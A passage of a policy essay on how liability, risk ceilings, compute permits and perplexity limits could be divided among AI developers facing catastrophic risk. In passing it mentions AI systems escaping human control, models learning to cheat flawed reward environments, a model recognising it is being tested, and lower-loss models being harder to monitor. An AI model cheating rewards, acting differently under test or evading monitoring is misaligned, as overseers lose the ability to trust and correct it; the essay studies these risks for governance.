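| Unknown model | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |
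| Several models combined | Negligent companies behind each | Probably the frontier developers in each chain | Liable companies, then other frontier developers |
| One model, plus a rival's pressure | Not the rival | Not the rival | The rival pays part of any excess |

Of the three schemes, only Friedman's charges the rival in the last row, and it does so because the rival belongs to the industry. A rival that never hurried anyone would pay on the same basis.

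Even the whole industry might not have enough money. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If each of five developers could pay $500 billion, one could cover about 3% of that loss and all five about 16%. Weil makes the same point in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal. One commenter expected joint and several liability to solve the problem of enormous damages. Weil replied that it would raise the largest loss victims could recover by "less than an order of magnitude" (less than tenfold), and that it would do little good if nobody was alive to sue.

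### Charging for near misses

Weil therefore wants to charge developers for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In the AXRP interview, Weil describes a system with two dangers: a 0.01% chance of a million deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. That works out to 100 expected deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At the $10 million per life that US regulators roughly use, the expected harm is $81 billion. The courts would spread this sum over the accidents that are small enough to compensate:

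average punitive award = expected harm too large to compensate ÷ expected number of smaller accidents

If the company expects twenty smaller accidents, it would pay an average of about $4 billion for each. If it expects only a one in ten chance of a single accident, it would have to pay $810 billion for that accident, which it probably couldn't afford. Weil says liability insurance is currently limited to about $10 billion. He also accepts that the proposal would not work well if developers expect few warning accidents.

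Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Preventing a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, for example, might do little to stop another system from escaping human control. Weil would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

This approach avoids dividing one enormous loss, because each developer pays for its own risk when its own system has an accident. But a court still has to decide how much of a shared risk is the developer's own. For the three reckless developers discussed earlier, each one's stand-alone risk was 25 times its marginal risk, so the choice of measure could change an award by a factor of 25. Weil would ask how much risk the developer should have thought it was taking when it released the system, but that doesn't settle whether to count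 the dangers that rivals had already created.

American courts now generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that never happened, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislation could also require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' abilities become more dangerous. A company that thought the risk was tiny would then have to convince an insurer of that.

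### The law at the end of 2026

The clearest rule for cases where several companies are liable is in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026 and treats AI systems as products. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that two or more companies liable for the same damage under the directive can be jointly and severally liable. The companies don't have to belong to the same supply chain, so the rule could cover A and B when their models combine. The victims would still need to know which defective products caused the damage.

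The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, but this presumption would not have helped them identify an unknown model. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and there have since been calls to revive it.

Colorado divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, but only in discrimination suits over important decisions that automated systems influenced. Nguyen and colleagues report that no American state has made AI products subject to strict liability.

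US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, it would let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer is available and solvent, the National Law Review reports. The deployer would therefore be a backup when the developer can't pay. That could help after a modest accident, but a hospital that uses A's model could hardly pay $500 billion.

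*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This matters because most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day in October 2026.

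Other proposals could limit such suits. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could prevent a state from using a measure like the ARCH Act. An Illinois bill would protect developers from suits over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed the bill.

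### How jurors divide the blame

When American courts divide liability by fault, a jury usually sets the percentages. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this. Each of 199 American participants judged two of four imaginary incidents. In one, an AI system deleted a company's data. In another, someone used AI to fake a kidnapping.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of those who passed the attention checks assigned fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be at fault because it is not a legal person, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

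One participant originally gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, but later gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money. Under several liability, the victim collects $30,000 from the company, instead of the $55,000 it would have owed with a 55% share. Under joint and several liability, the company could owe $75,000, everything except the victim's own share.

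Overall, the company did not take over all of the AI's blame in 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI. That is evidence of a problem only if the company should have taken over all of it. Better evidence is that in 27% of the cases, the victim or the user received more blame than they would have if everyone's share had grown in proportion.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly and contributes to an indivisible harm. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. Jurors might, however, assign a little invented fault to a rich company so that it has to pay for everything. When the researchers explained rules like this one and showed how much each party would owe, only 3.9% of participants' answers crossed a threshold that changed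 who had to pay, compared with 2.3% in the control group.

The accidents were small, the participants did not deliberate together, and none of the cases involved competing developers. But if people's percentages change this much when one party is removed from the list, exact shares for four developers would be an unreliable basis for limiting what victims can collect. Joint and several liability would at least make the developers, instead of the victims, bear most of the errors, and the developers could argue about the percentages among themselves.

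### The case against relying on liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They doubt that victims will always discover that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. Judges sometimes limit liability because the total would be enormous. Cases can also take years or decades, and developers would release many new models in that time.

They also warn of a kind of winner's curse. The more dangerous a company thinks its own models are, the more liability deters it, so the company that most underestimates the danger may release the most. Making rivals pay part of the damages might help a little, because it would give them a reason to question that company's optimism.

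In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article, he thinks they are emerging, and that relying on liability alone is inadequate and in some ways harmful. A company that looks for dangers creates evidence that its victims can use in court, so liability can discourage the research that society most needs. And a developer that has caused a ruinous accident might race faster, hoping to earn enough before the court rules to survive the judgment.

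One of Ramakrishnan's suggested remedies would use competition between developers to make them safer. After a catastrophe, a company could owe extra damages if it had failed to take a precaution that a comparable developer was already taking and that might have prevented the harm. Its directors could also be personally liable. If one developer started using a better safeguard, comparable developers would have a strong reason to copy it. This rule can't make a company adopt a safeguard that none of its rivals has tried, which is one reason Ramakrishnan also wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

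Weil disagrees, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe. He would rather give companies a financial reason to find out than rely on the government to write the right rules, though he doesn't oppose regulation that leaves liability in place. His argument is strong for accidents that a company could pay for. For a disaster that would bankrupt every developer, it depends on courts first awarding very large damages for smaller accidents, and no court has yet awarded punitive damages on that basis.

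## Could a limit on total AI risk be divided among developers?

A regulator could cap the total risk of an AI catastrophe and give each developer an allowance, instead of leaving victims to sue after a disaster.

### Sharing out one percent

Suppose the regulator will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and ten developers run equal and independent risks. Each may then run a risk of:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 0.1005%

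This is so close to a tenth of 1% that the regulator could simply divide by ten.

An eleventh developer running the same risk would raise the total to 1.1%. To bring it back to 1%, the regulator would have to lower everyone's allowance to about 0.091%, a 9% cut for each of the first ten. The regulator could hold back part of the total for newcomers, as some states do with pollution budgets for lakes. A reserve of 0.2% would leave 0.08% for each of the first ten and make room for two more developers.

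A flaw that all the developers share has the opposite effect. Suppose they all train on the same poisoned data, which has a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe in every model at once. Each developer can then add about 0.05% of its own, and the total is still 1%. Each developer's risk is now 0.55%, more than five times its 0.1% allowance, so the allowance is stricter than necessary when failures are correlated. But it is too lenient when an attack needs both A's model and B's, because neither creates that risk alone and an inspector who tested them separately would miss it.

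Developers also differ in size. Suppose one has half of the industry's computing power and nine others share the rest equally. Dividing the 1% by computing power gives the largest developer 0.5% and each of the others about 0.056%, while an equal division gives everyone 0.1%. The first method favors whichever developer is already largest, and the second could make a developer with a billion users take much greater precautions than a small laboratory. Neither method matches each developer's share to the danger it poses if the small laboratory releases a model without safeguards.

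### Can anyone measure a tenth of a percent?

A developer's risk has to be estimated from tests, models of how a disaster might unfold, and expert judgement, because counting disasters can't show whether the developer is within its allowance. Ten developers would have to go about 300 years without a catastrophe before their record alone showed, with 95% confidence, that their average risk was below 0.1% a year.

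Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such estimates "highly unreliable" for now. In theory they would prefer risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm, but they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then test its models for those abilities.

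This approach makes a 0.1% allowance more usable, but the estimate in the middle step is still uncertain. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. That incentive would be stronger under a shared ceiling, because a company with a low estimate could build more, or sell its spare allowance if the regulator allowed trading.

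Companies have so far said little about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. The companies often describe their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable condition.

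The scores measure what companies have promised on paper, so a careful company with a vague framework could score poorly. But the problem may be partly technical. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 75% on risk governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development.

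Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is much more detailed than a framework, but it also states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. It argues, for example, that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) that Anthropic has failed to notice, and that even if they do, other measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%, which is eight times the allowance. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.2%, the remaining chance is 0.08%, which is within the allowance. A regulator couldn't tell from the wording which estimate is right.

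METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

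METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which looked at the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, they are unlikely to agree on whether its risk is 0.08% or 0.12%.

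Capability thresholds may also become harder to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What the rules say about rivals

Many companies make this worse by using frameworks that compare a model with what rivals have already released. For example, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

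Suppose ten developers each run a 0.1% risk, and one of them raises its risk to 1%. The total becomes 1.9%. If the other nine then relaxed their safeguards until each ran a 0.9% risk, they would all still be stricter than the rival, but the total would be 8.7%. OpenAI's last condition should prevent this if each company considers the others' future changes as well as its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time.

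The law hasn't filled this gap. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the Code, each company decides whether the risk from its own model is acceptable. The Code also uses comparison, excusing a company from outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but it gives them a reason to promise little because they can be fined up to $1 million for violating what they publish.

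Neither the Code nor SB 53 provides for adding up the risks from different companies. The AI Office receives many of the frameworks, but it can't calculate a total from them because one company's "acceptable" can't be added to another's.

### Permits for computing power

A regulator could instead limit something that inspectors can count. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for the computing power that goes into high-stakes training runs. Cloud companies already meter and bill for computing power, and a government could cap the total. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, which would be lower for developers with better safeguards:

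permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ computing operations at a multiplier of 1, and the cap is 600 permits. Three developers each plan a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations:

| Developer | Computing power (10²⁴ operations) | Multiplier | Permits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| C | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | | 700 |

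The developers need 100 more permits than exist, so at least one of them has to change its plans. If a permit costs $1 million, C has to spend $400 million on permits for its run. Safeguards that lowered C's multiplier to 1 would save it $200 million, so C would be willing to spend up to that much on them. The developers would then need only 500 permits and could all go ahead.

To set the multiplier, evaluators only have to judge relative risk, such as that C's run is four times as dangerous as A's, without knowing the absolute risk of either. They could do this partly by testing the developers' safeguards on the same dangerous requests. Christoph compares this to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans. But a system based on relative risk can't guarantee a 1% ceiling. If every developer is ten times as dangerous as the regulator thinks, the cap will be far too high even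 if the multipliers are in the right proportion.

Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm". The same training run could produce a model that helps attackers or one that refuses to help them. The multiplier corrects for this only as well as the evaluators can predict the model's behavior.

A second difficulty is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could do with 600 permits what would have taken 4,800 at the start. The regulator would have to halve the cap each year just to keep the most powerful permitted models from improving.

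Recent figures from Anthropic suggest this is already a serious problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). SB 53 and the ARCH Act both use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. The lower threshold might bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, which makes the recommendation more credible.

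If permits apply only to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, developers could also avoid needing one by training a model in several stages or combining several smaller models. The common rule in Gan's racing model would prevent this because it counts all of a company's research computing. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary service to customers, which can run on the same chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power, so such accounting seems possible, at least for a company that cooperates.

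A cap on the computing power used to run models, rather than train them, would reward efficiency and save energy, but using less electricity doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### When one permit holder can cause the whole loss

Unlike the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, the danger from a unit of computing power may depend on who uses it, because the amount that goes into a single model may matter.

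Suppose ten developers hold 60 permits each and each create a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, so that the total risk is about 1%. One developer then buys the others' permits and uses all 600 for a single run. If risk rises with the square of computing power, using ten times as much raises that developer's risk a hundredfold, to 10%. The number of permits hasn't changed, but the total risk is ten times as high. This resembles the hot spots in the sulphur market, except that the added risk would fall on everyone.

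If risk rises only in proportion to computing power, a sale of permits between developers doesn't change the total risk. The sale could even reduce it, because a single developer has nobody to race against. Nobody knows which of these is right, so a cautious regulator would limit how many permits one developer could use for one model, even if that meant losing some of the savings from trading.

### A limit on perplexity

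OpenAI prefers to measure the finished model. A model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text that wasn't in its training data. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as picking among ten equally likely words. Researchers often use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

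Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such limits with perplexity as a shared metric. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, developed the idea on 30 November. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They haven't proposed a figure for it, named anyone to check compliance or suggested a penalty.

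As a measure, perplexity avoids two of the problems with computing power. It improves when algorithms do, so developers can't evade the limit by training more efficiently. They can't evade it by splitting a training run either, because the test applies to the final model.

But a perplexity limit is the same for every developer and doesn't divide a total, so the total risk can still grow with the number of developers, as it does with satellites.

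### Anthropic's reply

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

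| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the rules had banned any loss below 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

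Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, they could change how they finish pretraining without weakening the model that reinforcement learning later produces. They would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

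The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and mistakes in how they give rewards can teach a model to cheat. In an automated test of four recent Claude models, the one with the strongest pretraining scored lowest for misaligned behaviour, at 2.67, and the one with the weakest scored highest, at 3.19.

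Kaplan admits that this evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and the model with the best score was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test. Lower loss also brings a danger. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too.

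The first objection is much stronger than the third because it rests on OpenAI's own loss figures. Good auditing could partly answer the second, but a common limit would also need a common test. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company now measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, including tests of their ability to evade monitoring and of how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's role in developing new models and our ability to monitor them deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

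These tests would have to cover models that the public never sees. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Kaplan also supports waiting some days after training a new internal model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators can examine it.

The possible units for a limit compare as follows:

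| Unit | Can inspectors measure it? | Does it follow the danger? | Can allowances add up to a total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Not reliably | Yes | Approximately, if risks are small and independent |
| Training compute × multiplier | Compute yes, multiplier roughly | Loosely, and less as algorithms improve | Yes |
| Perplexity | Yes, with a common test | Partly, but it misses reinforcement learning | No |
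| Abilities after training | Yes, but it is getting harder | Better than perplexity | No |

Only the first two can be the unit for a cap on total risk, because abilities can't be added together the way kilograms of mercury can. Two models that each score 90 on capability are not equivalent to one that scores 180. A regulator could still use the other two to set the same limit for every model, and separately restrict how many developers may work near that limit.

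### Could the developers agree on it themselves?

Under US antitrust law, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, because customers would have less choice and pay more. Ten developers who divided a risk ceiling among themselves would be deciding how much each could build. They could argue that the purpose was safety, but American courts have usually been unsympathetic to competitors who claim that competition itself is dangerous.

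Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but he conceded that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

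Days later, on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regard the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. In December Anthropic said that it had talked with OpenAI about the pace of frontier development, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). The plaintiffs could cite such discussions, though they don't by themselves amount to an agreement.

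Kaplan describes OpenAI's plan as one that developers could adopt "individually", perhaps because any company can decide alone not to train a model beyond a certain perplexity. Anthropic has already acted alone in a similar way by delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Companies can't divide a fixed total by each acting alone, because the amount left for one depends on how much the others take.

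*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argues that safety talks can go ahead without one. That may be true of talks on testing methods or security, but an agreement limiting how much each company builds is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

Letting the companies choose how to divide the limit also calls for caution, because the leaders could favour themselves. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A division based on current computing power would protect the leaders' position, just as allowances based on past emissions favoured established polluters.

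### Could governments impose it?

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem because companies that obey a legal limit haven't agreed on it with each other. Congress could set a total limit and let an agency divide it, as the Clean Water Act does for polluted lakes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A uniform speed limit would be easier to pass than individual shares of the permitted risk, because Congress wouldn't have to decide which company deserves more.

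Federal legislation might remove other protections. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

An American cap would also cover only part of the risk. Suppose US developers stay within a combined 1%, while three foreign laboratories each run a 1% risk. The total risk is then about 3.9%. If the cap made American developers move their training abroad, the risk counted under the cap could fall without reducing the total.

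A treaty could close that gap if countries could check that the others were complying. Training runs are easier to find than most software projects because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. A well-run Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about three months. A run of 10²⁵ would need only 3,000 chips for the same time, and they would be considerably easier to hide.

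Anthropic's disclosure therefore makes verification look harder. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that some plans for international agreements depend on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train one. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had referred only to "most" of this year's models, so the largest ones may have needed more. Even so, better algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips needed for training, and inspectors will have to find smaller clusters.

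Inspectors could learn more from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. But the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, but the public version omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence because the information could help other developers move faster.

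Evaluators could keep such secrets and report only whether a developer had stayed within its limit. The other developers and their governments would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence. The United States and China would find that hard. They have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't require either country to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.
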